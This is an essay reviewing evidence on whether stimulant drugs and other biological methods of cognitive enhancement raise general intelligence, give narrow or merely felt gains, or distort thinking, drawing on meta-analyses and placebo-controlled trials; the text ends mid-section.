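# Does Biological Cognitive Enhancement Make People More Capable or Distort Them?

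## What would count as a more capable mind

Cognitive enhancement means improving a mental function beyond its normal healthy state. The biological methods are drugs, electrical or magnetic brain stimulation, and genetic change. Healthy people already take stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin), which treats attention disorders, and modafinil, which treats the sleep disorder narcolepsy, to try to study or work better. Genetic methods for greatly increasing intelligence are still proposals, and some supporters hope that smarter people would be better able to make advanced AI safe. People disagree about whether biological methods improve thinking in general, or whether the gains are small, limited to a few tasks, partly imagined, or offset by losses in other mental functions.

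A student with an essay due in the morning takes modafinil at ten in the evening, works until dawn, and hands the essay in convinced that it is her best. It gets a better mark than her last one. The drug may have made her reason better, or it may have kept her awake for six more hours of her ordinary reasoning. It may have made a dull topic absorbing, so that she checked references she would normally have skipped. Perhaps it only made her feel sharp, and the pressure of the deadline improved the essay. Or it may have improved her concentration but made her thinking less flexible, so that the essay earned its mark for thoroughness but missed a more interesting argument. Her conviction and the mark are consistent with all of these explanations.

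### Enhancement, g and IQ

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, define an enhancement as an intervention that either improves some subsystem, such as long-term memory, beyond its normal healthy state in some individual, or adds a new capacity, such as a sense for magnetic fields. They say explicitly that an enhancement in this sense may be undesirable. Sweat glands that respond more strongly to heat would qualify, though most people have no reason to want them, and a better memory might have side effects that outweigh its benefits. Because improving one subsystem is enough, the student's tablet could be a true enhancement and still leave her worse off.

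*Pills or Push-Ups?* (Caviola and Faber, 2015), a review of drugs, computer training, exercise and sleep, defines cognitive enhancement as an intervention that aims to improve mental functioning beyond what good health requires. Unlike Bostrom and Sandberg's definition, this one doesn't require an actual improvement, so a useless pill counts as long as someone takes it to think better. That is fine for describing the practice but awkward for asking whether it works.

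Whether improving one mental subsystem makes a mind more capable depends on how mental abilities are related. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, such as repeating digits backwards and copying a pattern with coloured blocks. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and inferred a common factor behind it, general cognitive ability, or g. Gottfredson and colleagues, cited in *Genetics and intelligence differences*, describe it as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn quickly. When a varied group of people takes a varied set of tests, g accounts for around 40 per cent of the variance in scores. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* reports that hundreds of studies have replicated this result. Much of the remaining variance comes from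 broad domains such as memory or processing speed, and from skills specific to single tests.

The g factor does not depend much on the choice of tests. If a large group takes two quite different sets of tests, the g from one correlates highly with the g from the other. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* still describes the cause of g as a mystery, and some critics doubt that g exists as a single thing. *How Specific Abilities Might Throw 'g' a Curve* sets out their argument that each test requires several mental processes, and that tests correlate only because the processes they require overlap. It also covers the harsh replies this argument has drawn. If g reflects one underlying property of a brain, one well-aimed change might improve performance on every test. If g comes from overlap, a general gain would require improving many processes, or one that nearly every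 test needs.

IQ is the usual measure of g. An IQ test combines scores from varied tasks and places the total on a scale with a population average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The score shows where a person stands relative to others. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, Haier (2014) criticizes reports of gains from brain training for treating IQ points like inches or grams, which have a true zero. A five-point rise shows that someone did better on the test, but more evidence is needed to conclude that they became more intelligent.

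IQ also leaves out a lot. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on how human intelligence amplification might increase the danger from AI, defines intelligence as the ability to solve any problem where thinking is the bottleneck. This includes judgement, creativity, wisdom, performance under stress and taste. The essay acknowledges that traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase in practice, so it falls back on discussing IQ. It adds in a parenthesis that raising only the easily measured traits "could be distortive somehow". This worry is vague, but reasonable for any programme that selects for a test score.

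### Four possible outcomes

A general gain improves performance on many different mental tasks because the common factor has risen. Someone with a general gain might solve number puzzles, rotate shapes in their head and follow an unfamiliar argument better than before, without having practised any of these. A narrow gain is limited to particular tasks, so someone might recall longer word lists but reason no better than before.

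A cosmetic gain makes a person feel or appear more able without improving their performance. The student thinks her pages are brilliant, but a marker who doesn't know about the tablet gives her the usual grade. Distortion is a gain in one mental function that comes with a loss in another, changed motives, or a harmful imbalance between abilities. An example is a programmer who can now concentrate for nine hours but no longer notices that the whole approach is wrong.

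Distortion may accompany either a narrow gain or a general one. A narrow gain may be well worth having for someone with a narrow need, such as a lorry driver who mostly wants to stay awake at three in the morning.

### How a general gain would show itself

A rise in total score cannot separate a general gain from a narrow one. The pattern across tests can, at least in principle. Every test has a g-loading, which is the correlation between scores on that test and the common factor. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that g accounts for, so a test with a loading of 0.8 is mostly a measure of general ability (64 per cent), while a loading of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance to other things. If a treatment raises g and nothing else, then

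expected gain on a test = g-loading × gain in g

with both gains in standard deviations. Suppose a treatment raises g by 0.3 standard deviations, the equivalent of 4.5 IQ points. Tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 should then rise by 0.24, 0.21 and 0.15. A treatment that only makes people more alert gives a different picture. The figures for alertness below are illustrative.

| Test | g-loading | Gain if g rises by 0.3 | Gain if only alertness rises |
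|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Working memory | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Reaction speed | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Both columns of gains add up to 0.60. A researcher who looked only at the total would see the same result twice.

Caffeine fits the alertness column fairly closely. According to *A Systematic Review of the Effect of Dietary Supplements on Cognitive Performance*, it improves alertness, vigilance and reaction time but has not been shown to improve memory or decision-making. *Should Coffee Consumers Not Have Their Habitual Morning Coffee* gives a more favourable account of caffeine and memory, and notes that working memory and mental flexibility both depend on attention. A treatment that acts only on attention might therefore raise scores slightly on many tests and be mistaken for a more general enhancement.

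Applying this logic to a drug requires two further cautions. First, the tests must measure something that a change in present ability can affect. Vocabulary has a respectable g-loading but would be useless here, because an adult who takes a tablet at noon will not know more words at one o'clock, however much the tablet has raised g. Second, the sample must be large enough. With fifty people in each group, the standard error on any one gain is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is much larger than the gap between 0.24 and 0.15. For that gap to reach twice its standard error, each group would need about 1,200 people, if the two tests correlate at 0.4, as their loadings imply. The lopsided alertness pattern would usually show up with fifty people per group, so small trials can expose a narrow gain much more easily than they can establish a general one.

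The best example is schooling, which raises IQ scores although it is not a biological intervention. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people and estimated a gain of roughly 1 to 5 IQ points per additional year of schooling. The data could not reliably show whether schooling had raised general intelligence (g) or only particular skills, because the vast majority of the studies looked at specific tests and did not estimate a common factor.

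*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) had already examined that question in 1,091 people from the Lothian Birth Cohort. Most of them had taken an intelligence test in 1947, as eleven-year-olds in a survey of Scottish schoolchildren, and they took ten varied tests at about the age of 70. Scores on all ten correlated positively with one another, with correlations from .16 to .62. The paper compared three statistical models, each of which took account of ability at age 11. In Model A, extra schooling raises test scores only by raising g. Model B keeps that path and adds direct links from schooling to particular tests. Model C has only the direct links.

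Model C fitted best, scoring 53,496 on the Akaike information criterion, against 53,506 for Model B and 53,515 for Model A. Lower scores are better, and the criterion penalises a model for each extra parameter. Schooling was associated with higher scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on story recall. The three tests that showed no link all involve holding a short sequence in mind. Improvement on seven tests is a broad benefit in everyday terms, but the gains did not follow the pattern across the tests that a rise in g would have produced. This is perhaps unsurprising, since *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes schools' main purpose as training specific knowledge and skills, with effects on reasoning and memory as a possible extra.

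The result has several limitations. The three models are almost indistinguishable on measures of absolute fit. When one re-analysis adjusted every test score for IQ at age 11, Model C's advantage over Model B became marginal (p = .04). The study did not assign years of schooling at random, and nearly sixty years passed between the tests, so an early general benefit could have faded. The factor called g also differs slightly between the models, because in Model C schooling accounts for some of what the tests share.

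The study also had only one childhood test to control for earlier ability. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, which deals with higher education, finds that studies of this type overstate the benefit when they ignore the unreliability of such tests. But here the flaw probably biases the results against the study's conclusion, because leftover differences in general ability between people with longer and shorter schooling would look like an effect on g and so favour Model A, which did worst. Overall, the study is decent evidence that IQ scores can rise for decades without a matching rise in g, and stronger evidence that the question can be answered empirically.

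*We Can Boost IQ* (Stankov and Lee, 2020) presents a counter-case. It reanalyses an experiment in the former Yugoslavia in which R. Kvashchev gave adolescents three years of training in creative problem-solving. An earlier analysis had found an average increase of 7 IQ points across 28 tests. Stankov and Lee calculate an advantage of 10 points over the control group, and 15 on their preferred measures of fluid and crystallised intelligence (roughly, reasoning and accumulated knowledge). Improvement in a narrow skill is hard to square with an average gain across so many tests. Still, the average doesn't show whether gains were larger on the tests that load more heavily on general intelligence, and the training may have included practice at tasks similar to the tests.

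### How large a gain, and compared with whom

Researchers usually express a treatment's effect as a standardised mean difference, d, which is the treated group's average score minus the untreated group's, divided by the spread of scores. A d of 0.2 moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, or 3 points on the IQ scale. A randomly chosen treated person will then score higher than a randomly chosen untreated person about 56 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if the treatment did nothing. Some drugs have effects of this size; Caviola and Faber cite a pooled value of 0.20 for methylphenidate on one kind of short-term memory. *HIA and X-risk part 2* is concerned with strong intelligence amplification, which means a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to genius. That is a d of 2 to 3.3, ten to seventeen times as large.

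Test scores can easily rise by 0.2 standard deviations without any drug. *Is trying harder enough?* reports an experiment in which 500 adults took two equally difficult versions of a paper-folding test, one shortly after the other. Their average score rose from 4.79 to 5.21 out of 10, a gain of nearly 0.2 standard deviations. If they had taken a drug between the two versions, it would have seemed to improve their scores.

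This is why the better drug trials use a placebo, a tablet that looks the same but contains nothing active. Researchers assign the tablets at random, and neither the participants nor the people testing them know who got which. Both groups get the same practice and, ideally, have the same hopes, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of what the drug did. Trials need to control for these hopes because lay people overestimate how well such drugs work, as Caviola and Faber report. Participants may still recognize a stimulant by its effects, such as the raised heart rate that methylphenidate consistently causes.

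If hope makes people try harder, the extra effort now appears to raise their scores on short tests only a little or not at all. An influential 2011 meta-analysis concluded that cash incentives raise test scores by 0.64 standard deviations, but some of its largest effects came from fraudulent research, and it was retracted in 2025. In the paper-folding experiment, half of the 500 participants could earn £2 by beating their first score. The offer raised the effort they said they would make, but that increase had no detectable effect on their scores. A repeat with 1,237 people also found no significant effect, although its margin of error was too wide to rule out a real one.

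A smaller study in the same paper is relevant to the student's confidence. People's ratings of their own effort correlated with their scores when they gave the ratings after the test (.24), but hardly at all when they gave them before it (.03). They seem to have judged how hard they had tried partly by how well the test had gone. But writing an essay all night is different from taking a three-minute test, and persistence helps a lot with the essay, whether or not it improves g.

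The trial also has to test healthy, rested people. Bostrom and Sandberg observe that it is easier to see how medicine could repair a broken part of a system than how anyone could improve a system that already works well. A stimulant that helps a patient with an attention disorder may be making up for a deficit. Someone who takes modafinil after missing a night's sleep may recover some of the performance they lost, which is useful but isn't enhancement on the definition above. The same dose may do little for a rested, healthy person, or even make them worse. Caviola and Faber report that methylphenidate and modafinil tend to help low performers more than high performers. So even with a placebo and a blind marker, the student's case would mostly be evidence about tired people, and would provide little evidence of what the tablet could do for her after a full night's sleep.

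It can be hard to identify the normal healthy state from which to measure enhancement. Caffeine studies often ask regular consumers to abstain overnight, and some researchers argue that most of the benefit these studies find is relief from withdrawal. If so, caffeine would mostly return regular consumers to the level of people who don't use it. *Recent Caffeine Drinking Associates with Cognitive Function in the UK Biobank* reports that other researchers reject this argument because some studies show similar improvements in people who do not normally consume caffeine, or in regular consumers who are not in withdrawal.

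## Narrow gains: what drugs change on mental tests

Three drugs, methylphenidate, amphetamine and modafinil, have become the test case for cognitive enhancement, mostly for practical reasons. Doctors already prescribe them for attention disorders and narcolepsy, so researchers know roughly which doses people tolerate. Unlike a genetic change, a tablet works within hours and wears off, so the same volunteer can come back a week later for a placebo, which makes a clean experiment fairly cheap. Healthy people also take the drugs already, though it is hard to say how many. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) puts lifetime use between 5 and 55 per cent, depending on the survey and on which drugs it counts.

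All three drugs act on dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that nerve cells release into the gaps between them. Transporter proteins normally carry these chemicals back into the cell that released them. Methylphenidate blocks the transporters, so more dopamine and noradrenaline stay in the gap. Amphetamine does this too, and also drives dopamine out of the stores inside the cell. Modafinil binds only weakly to the dopamine transporter, and how it works is less clear. It keeps people awake with less of the rewarding effect that makes other stimulants addictive.

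Extra dopamine can have at least two effects, one on mental control and one on wakefulness. *Functional neuroanatomy of dopaminergic arousal systems* (Szabadi, 2025) describes a direct path from the midbrain to the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and mental control, and an indirect path through the nucleus accumbens, which helps to keep the cortex awake. In mice, activating the far end of the indirect path increased arousal, but activating the far end of the direct path did not. A stimulant might therefore change how well someone thinks or only how awake they are, and either change could raise a test score.

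### What the pooled trials found

*Modafinil and methylphenidate for neuroenhancement in healthy individuals* (Repantis, Schlattmann and colleagues, 2010), an early attempt to pool the trials, included one surprisingly large effect. Caviola and Faber report that methylphenidate improved memory by 1.4 standard deviations, which would lift an average person to the 92nd percentile. The review's overall conclusions were much more cautious. According to *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014), the data on methylphenidate were too limited for a firm conclusion, and the hoped-for benefit to attention did not appear. Modafinil did improve attention in well-rested people.

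Five years later, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva, Hook and Farah, 2015) pooled 48 double-blind, placebo-controlled studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate, with 1,409 participants. The effects below are standardised mean differences (d), before and after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones.

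| Function | Studies | d | d after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory control (holding back an automatic response) | 24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Working memory | 20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Memory up to 30 minutes after learning | 12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Memory from an hour to a week after learning | 11 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The correction assumes that small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect, some too high and some too low. If the low results are missing, they probably went unpublished. The method finds the high results that have no low counterpart, adds an invented mirror image for each, and recalculates the average. After this correction, the estimated effect on inhibitory control was unchanged. The effect on short-delay memory became statistically indistinguishable from zero, as the effect on working memory already was in the main analysis.

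The effect on delayed memory is the largest and the hardest to interpret. The six biggest results came from one laboratory, which gave low doses, studied only men, and often tested them after longer intervals. The lopsided scatter might reflect these real differences between studies, in which case 0.26 is too low. Ten of the eleven studies also used amphetamine, so the 0.45 is very weak evidence about methylphenidate, although Caviola and Faber attribute it to that drug. The same goes for the 0.20 for short-delay memory, where ten of the twelve studies used amphetamine.

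Small trials probably explain most of the fall from 1.4. Suppose 16 people take a drug on one day and a placebo on another, and their scores on the two days correlate at 0.7, the value Roberts and colleagues assume when a paper doesn't report one. The measured effect has to reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2, the trial will reach that threshold about one time in six, and the measured effect will then be at least twice the true one. If mostly significant results are published, early estimates will be large and then shrink as more trials and unpublished results are included. Ilieva and colleagues wrote to twenty researchers asking for unpublished results.

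Roberts and colleagues then analysed each of the three drugs separately, using 47 studies of rested adults. An asterisk marks an effect statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Function | Methylphenidate | Amphetamine | Modafinil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.43* | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Sustained attention | 0.42* | 1.08 | −0.13 |
| Inhibitory control | 0.27* | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Updating working memory | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.28* |
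| Spatial working memory | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Switching between tasks | 0.02 | one study only | −0.02 |
| Selective attention | 0.03 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| All functions together | 0.21* | 0.21 | 0.12* |

The asterisks make the drugs look more different than they are. Modafinil and methylphenidate have the same estimated effect on inhibitory control, and only the precision differs. The two very large estimates for amphetamine come from three and two studies, and both confidence intervals start well below zero. Roberts and colleagues conclude that amphetamine produces no improvement and that researchers can probably drop it. That seems too strong, because its overall estimate is identical to methylphenidate's (0.21), with a wider interval (−0.06 to 0.47). Amphetamine also shows no effect on recall in this analysis, which is odd because it supplied nearly all the evidence for the best memory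 effect in the previous one. The recall estimate comes from only three studies, so the matter is still open.

A test of whether each drug's effect varies across mental functions found clear variation for methylphenidate (p = .01) but not for modafinil (p = .25). Modafinil's one statistically significant effect could therefore easily be due to chance. That effect is also sensitive to the removal of single results, as is methylphenidate's effect on inhibitory control. Methylphenidate's effects on recall and sustained attention are more robust.

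The true effects may be even smaller. Roberts and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of publication bias, but 22 relevant papers lacked usable figures, and many of those had reported no effect. The analysis also used the highest dose in each study, the hardest version of each task, and the testing time closest to the drug's peak in the blood. These choices should, if anything, make the drugs look more effective.

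The table omits planning because Roberts and colleagues count the usual planning puzzles as tests of inhibitory control. They also summarise an earlier meta-analysis of stimulants, which found a small gain in processing speed but none in planning or decision-making. For modafinil, *The impact of neuroscience on society* (Sahakian, Bruhl and colleagues, 2015) mentions better performance on the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning a sequence of moves.

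### A trial of methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine

In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 48 healthy men aged 21 to 36, in groups of 16, to take 20 mg of methylphenidate, 200 mg of modafinil or 200 mg of caffeine. Each man came to the laboratory twice, about a week apart, and took his drug on one visit and a placebo on the other. Neither the men nor the staff knew which was which. The men were told to arrive well rested, and testing began in the early afternoon, 90 minutes after they took the tablet.

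Participants learned 72 words on a screen, recalled them about 20 minutes later, and recalled them again by telephone the next day. They also heard lists of related words designed to provoke false memories, repeated digits backwards, joined up numbers against the clock, thought of unusual uses for objects, and pressed a button whenever a counter appeared. Their reasoning test, the closest the trial came to measuring g, was ten minutes of matrix puzzles, in which they worked out which figure completed a pattern.

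After correction for the 45 statistical comparisons, methylphenidate improved only one test score, next-day word recall. The men recalled 20.7 words, against 14.1 after the placebo, and also reported less fatigue. Caffeine shortened reaction times on the button task from 403 to 390 milliseconds, and modafinil had no significant effect. No drug made performance significantly worse on any test.

Repantis and colleagues describe the memory effect as rather small, but six and a half extra words is about 0.7 standard deviations, more than either later meta-analysis would suggest. With 16 men and so many comparisons, the effect that stands out is likely to be an overestimate. The evidence that the drugs seem to improve different abilities is not very secure either. Reaction times fell by 21 milliseconds on methylphenidate, 13 on caffeine and 12 on modafinil, so caffeine's effect was not unusually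 large, only more consistent from man to man.

The results for reasoning were inconclusive. The men got 74 per cent of the puzzles they attempted right on methylphenidate and 68 per cent on placebo, while scores on modafinil and caffeine were slightly lower than on placebo. None of these differences was significant. For methylphenidate, the published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of about 0.3 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.8. The score was also a percentage of the puzzles attempted, so a man who solved twelve out of sixteen would score the same as one who solved six out of eight. It therefore could not show greater speed at the same accuracy, which might well count as better reasoning. Repantis and colleagues call the trial a pilot and say that it was too small to detect the effects they think likely.

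### Could g have risen anyway?

The usual argument that stimulants produce only narrow gains starts from their uneven effects. Methylphenidate helps people remember words and stay attentive during a dull task, but it has no obvious effect on their ability to work with several pieces of information at once or switch between rules. If it improved thinking in general, these abilities should improve too.

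If a drug improved test scores only by raising g, the expected gain on each test would be the test's g-loading times the gain in g. Suppose methylphenidate's gain of 0.43 standard deviations on recall came entirely from a rise in g, and recall has a loading of 0.5. Then g would have risen by 0.86 standard deviations, or 13 IQ points, and updating working memory, with a loading of perhaps 0.7, should have improved by 0.60. The measured improvement was 0.06, with a confidence interval reaching only 0.37. If recall also had a loading of 0.7, the predicted improvement in updating would still be 0.43. These loadings are illustrative, but no plausible choice makes a rise in g a good explanation of the gain in recall.

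The drugs could still have raised g slightly. A drug could improve recall for a specific reason and also raise g by 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 IQ points. Updating should then improve by 0.07, which is almost exactly what the trials found, though trials this small cannot distinguish such an effect from zero. In Ilieva and colleagues' analysis, the interval for the corrected working memory effect extends up to 0.20. Dividing that by 0.7 gives a rise in g of just under 0.3 standard deviations. If working memory is a fair stand-in, the evidence is compatible with anything from no general gain to a gain of about 4 IQ points. The evidence rules out a gain of 30 points from these drugs at these doses.

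Working memory has to serve as a proxy for g because few trials measured anything better. Ilieva and colleagues excluded intelligence tests as outside the scope of their analysis, and Roberts and colleagues had no category for them. Even a trial with one good reasoning test would not be enough, since a gain could be specific to that test. Testing whether a drug raises g would require a large trial with varied tests, analysed the way Ritchie and colleagues analysed schooling.

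Easy tests might also have concealed a broader benefit. Psychologists designed many simple tests to detect impairment, and healthy people often score close to the maximum on them, which leaves little room for a drug to help. Battleday and Brem (2015) reviewed the modafinil trials with this problem in mind in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*. In PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015), they report that the benefits looked stronger, and covered attention, memory and executive function, once they took the tests' difficulty into account. The same problem appeared in a study of methylphenidate. Batistela, Bueno and colleagues (2016), in *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, found no cognitive effect at any of several doses, but some participants had near-perfect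 scores on the attention tests with or without the drug.

Still, ceilings can't fully explain the small effects. Roberts and colleagues chose the hardest version of each task and found an overall modafinil effect of 0.12. Ilieva and colleagues checked whether studies with suspected ceilings had smaller effects and found no difference, although they suspected a ceiling in so few studies that the check was weak. The case for modafinil as a broad enhancer depends on demanding tests that researchers have not used often enough.

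Even the gain in memory may be a gain in wakefulness. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, a review of the non-medical use of these drugs, notes that stimulants have larger effects on people who have missed sleep, and that improvements in memory may follow indirectly from better vigilance. Ilieva and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the drugs strengthen the storage of memories after learning, because the benefit in their analysis was larger after a long delay than after a short one.

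The trial of three stimulants doesn't settle this. The men on methylphenidate were already 7.7 words ahead after 20 minutes and were 6.5 words ahead the next day, so most of their advantage could have come from paying better attention to the list in the first place. (The early difference did not survive the correction for multiple comparisons.)

### When a narrow gain is enough

The drugs can still be useful even if they don't raise g. A modest average improvement can matter a great deal when the danger comes from rare lapses, such as a pilot missing a warning light on a night flight. Suppose she misses a warning whenever her attention falls more than two standard deviations below its usual level, which happens 2.3 per cent of the time. An improvement of 0.42 standard deviations, methylphenidate's estimated effect on sustained attention, would cut that to 0.8 per cent. This calculation is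 only suggestive, because it treats the variation between people as if it were the variation in one pilot's attention, but it shows why calling an effect "small" is a poor guide to its practical value.

Surgeons are a better-documented case. Sahakian and colleagues describe a trial in which modafinil improved working memory, planning, decision-making and mental flexibility in sleep-deprived doctors, without the tremor that caffeine can cause. None of the pooled trials found nearly as broad a benefit in rested people. Lack of sleep impairs many mental functions, so a drug that counteracts it may restore many of them at once. This is mostly repair rather than enhancement, though the distinction may not matter to a patient in surgery.

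For rested people, sleep and exercise are cheaper options. Caviola and Faber compared them with the drugs and concluded that the drugs were no more effective. A bout of exercise moderately improves memory, and some of the benefits last up to 48 hours. Sleep has moderate effects on memory for facts and events and sometimes very large ones on learned skills. Even in people who are not short of sleep, a short daytime nap can help some kinds of memory about as much as a full night's sleep.

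Caviola and Faber compared the methods across separate literatures because they knew of no meta-analysis that compared them directly. Their comparison is biased in both directions. Researchers can't give volunteers a placebo run or a placebo nap, so expectations may inflate the figures for exercise and sleep. But the review also took the figure of 1.4 for methylphenidate and memory at face value, and later estimates make the drugs look less impressive than they did in 2015. The options also affect one another, because stimulants can cause insomnia, as they did for a few men in the trial of three stimulants. A student who takes a tablet at ten in the evening to study longer loses some of the sleep that would have helped her remember the material.

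### Beyond the first dose

Almost everything above concerns a single dose. Ilieva and colleagues found one study of repeated doses but left it out because it was not comparable with the rest. Roberts and colleagues used only the first day's results from longer studies. These analyses therefore do not cover a student who takes methylphenidate throughout a term or a programmer who takes modafinil every working day.

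The little evidence on repeated use is not encouraging. According to Sahakian and colleagues, the few studies in healthy people mainly report that participants felt more energetic and awake. The 2010 review found that repeated doses of modafinil kept people awake through a long period without sleep but did not stop their mental performance from deteriorating, and may have made them overconfident about it. So a surgeon who gets through one bad night on modafinil cannot assume that it will help her through a second.

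In rested people, the benefit could fade or accumulate with daily use. The brain adapts to repeated stimulants, and Szabadi notes that users can become less sensitive to some effects and more sensitive to others. If the gain in memory faded after a few weeks, the first-dose figures would overstate the drug's value. If the gain lasted, someone who remembered slightly more from each day's study might know considerably more by the end of a degree, and would be better at many things as a result, without any change in g. Trials lasting months could show which happens, provided that they tested people both on and off the drug.

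## Cosmetic gains: feeling sharper without performing better

Stimulants change how people feel much more reliably than they change test scores. In *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall* (Weyandt, White and colleagues, 2018), 13 healthy students took 30 mg of Adderall, a brand of mixed amphetamine salts, on one day and a placebo on another. At its peak, the drug raised heart rate by 1.25 standard deviations, the feeling of being high by 1.04, and energetic good mood by 0.71. Its effects on cognitive tests were mostly small, and some were negative. People who feel that good while working could easily conclude that they are working well.

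### Three meanings of "cosmetic"

The psychiatrist Peter Kramer coined the phrase "cosmetic psychopharmacology" for what he saw in some of his patients on the antidepressant Prozac. His book *Listening to Prozac*, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), describes patients who became "better than well", with extra energy and more social appeal. Kramer later told The Carlat Report that he meant using medication to move from one normal state to another that other people reward more, and that he had not been recommending it. Critics doubted that this happened. The Los Angeles Times article argues that patients whose long-standing symptoms lift are just feeling normal, and the Los Angeles Review of Books' *How Anecdotes Sell Drugs* calls the "better than well" claim false.

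In *Cosmetic neurology* (2004), Chatterjee extended the idea to thinking. He reviewed how treatments for neurological disease might improve movement, thought and mood in healthy people. In a 2004 press release, *Future of Cosmetic Neurology Debated*, the American Academy of Neurology explained that this would go beyond botulinum toxin for wrinkles. In 2008 de Jongh and colleagues titled their review of drugs for cognition, mood and social behaviour "Botox for the brain".

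In this literature, a "cosmetic" treatment usually means an elective one, which a healthy person chooses but does not need. The word also suggests a superficial change in how able a person appears, without any change in their ability. For example, a nervous candidate might take a drug and speak fluently at an interview while knowing no more than before. Or the gain may be illusory, and the candidate leaves convinced that she answered well when her answers were no better than usual.

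Whether a treatment is elective doesn't affect whether it works. A tablet that added 15 IQ points to a healthy adult would be cosmetic in Chatterjee's sense, but it would make her more capable. This section is about superficial and illusory gains, which need different evidence. Researchers can detect an illusory gain by comparing how well people think they did with their scores. To show that a gain is superficial, they first have to decide what counts as ability, which is the harder task with stimulants.

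### A trial that measured belief as well as performance

In *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts*, Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2012) recruited 46 healthy adults aged 21 to 30 who had never used stimulants. Each person took a full set of tests three times, first with no pill and then, double-blind and in random order, on 20 mg of mixed amphetamine salts and on a placebo.

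The tests produced 13 scores and covered an unusually wide range of tasks for a stimulant trial. Participants had to remember faces and words, repeat digits, recognize when a shape matched the one shown two earlier, hold back automatic responses, find a word that linked three others, and trace simple figures hidden inside complicated ones. They also solved matrix puzzles and practice questions for the SAT, the American college entrance test. The drug improved none of the scores. Some of the scores appear below, along with participants' ratings of how they felt the pill had affected them.

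| Measure | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled, out of 25 | 4.50 | 4.59 |
| Matrix puzzles solved, out of 12 | 8.19 | 8.11 |
| SAT maths answers, out of 27 | 13.76 | 13.07 |
| SAT verbal answers, out of 48 | 30.73 | 30.29 |
| Rated effect of the pill (50 = no effect) | 50.25 | 55.18 |

The trial had a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation on any one test, but it could easily have missed effects as small as those in the pooled trials. The analysis of the matrix puzzles, which come closest to measuring g, included 37 people. If their scores on the two days correlate at 0.5, the margin of error is about a third of a standard deviation, or 5 IQ points, in either direction, which is enough to rule out a large improvement in reasoning but not a small one.

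Some people may have improved more than others. Participants who scored below the median without a pill did better on the drug than on placebo in three of the 13 tests: word recall, hidden figures and matrix puzzles. If the tests were independent, chance would produce three or more such results only about one time in forty, so this is suggestive. Participants who scored above the median without a pill tended to do slightly worse on the drug in the same three tests.

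The illusion of improvement was much weaker than the trial's reputation might suggest. On the scale used for the ratings in the last row of the table, 75 meant that the pill had "somewhat improved" performance. The average rating on the drug was about a fifth of the way from no effect to that point, and the difference from placebo only just reached statistical significance (p = .05).

The spread of the ratings is more striking than the average. The standard deviation was 4 points on placebo and 15 on the drug. Nearly everyone on placebo said, correctly, that the pill had done nothing. People on the drug noticed that they had taken something but disagreed about whether it had helped, and quite a few probably thought it had made them worse. The drug itself produced the perceived benefit, presumably by making people feel more awake and cheerful. Weyandt and colleagues suggest that a placebo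 effect explains it, but that can't be right, because the people who took a placebo perceived almost no benefit.

Participants who felt most improved were no more likely to have improved. Across all the tests taken that day, the correlation between felt and measured benefit was −.06. One test of inhibitory control showed a positive correlation (.33, p = .04), but with eleven correlations tested, the chance of at least one false positive is nearly even.

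Weyandt and colleagues asked their 13 students the same question and found no significant difference. Ratings averaged 47.5 on Adderall and 44.4 on placebo, so in both conditions the students thought, if anything, that the pill had harmed them. The 3-point gap is close enough to the larger trial's 5-point gap that the two results don't really conflict. A 1964 trial cited by Ilieva and colleagues also points towards overconfidence. People overestimated their marks on a calculus test, and did so by more after taking amphetamine.

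Felt and measured benefits can also occur together. In the trial of three stimulants by Repantis and colleagues, methylphenidate reduced fatigue and improved next-day recall in the same men. But the volunteers in *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reported greater wellbeing on 40 mg than on placebo and did no better on any test. Feeling sharper seems to be poor evidence of whether a drug has improved performance, so a student who wants to know whether a tablet helps her would have to look at her work.

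### What users think they gain

Stimulant users do not mainly claim that the drugs make them cleverer, so this illusion probably doesn't explain the drugs' popularity. In *Enhancement stimulants*, Ilieva and Farah (2013) surveyed 40 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania who had taken stimulants without a prescription to help with their work. The students rated the drugs' effect on 14 aspects of their minds, on a scale where 4 meant no effect, 5 somewhat helpful, 6 very helpful and 7 extremely helpful.

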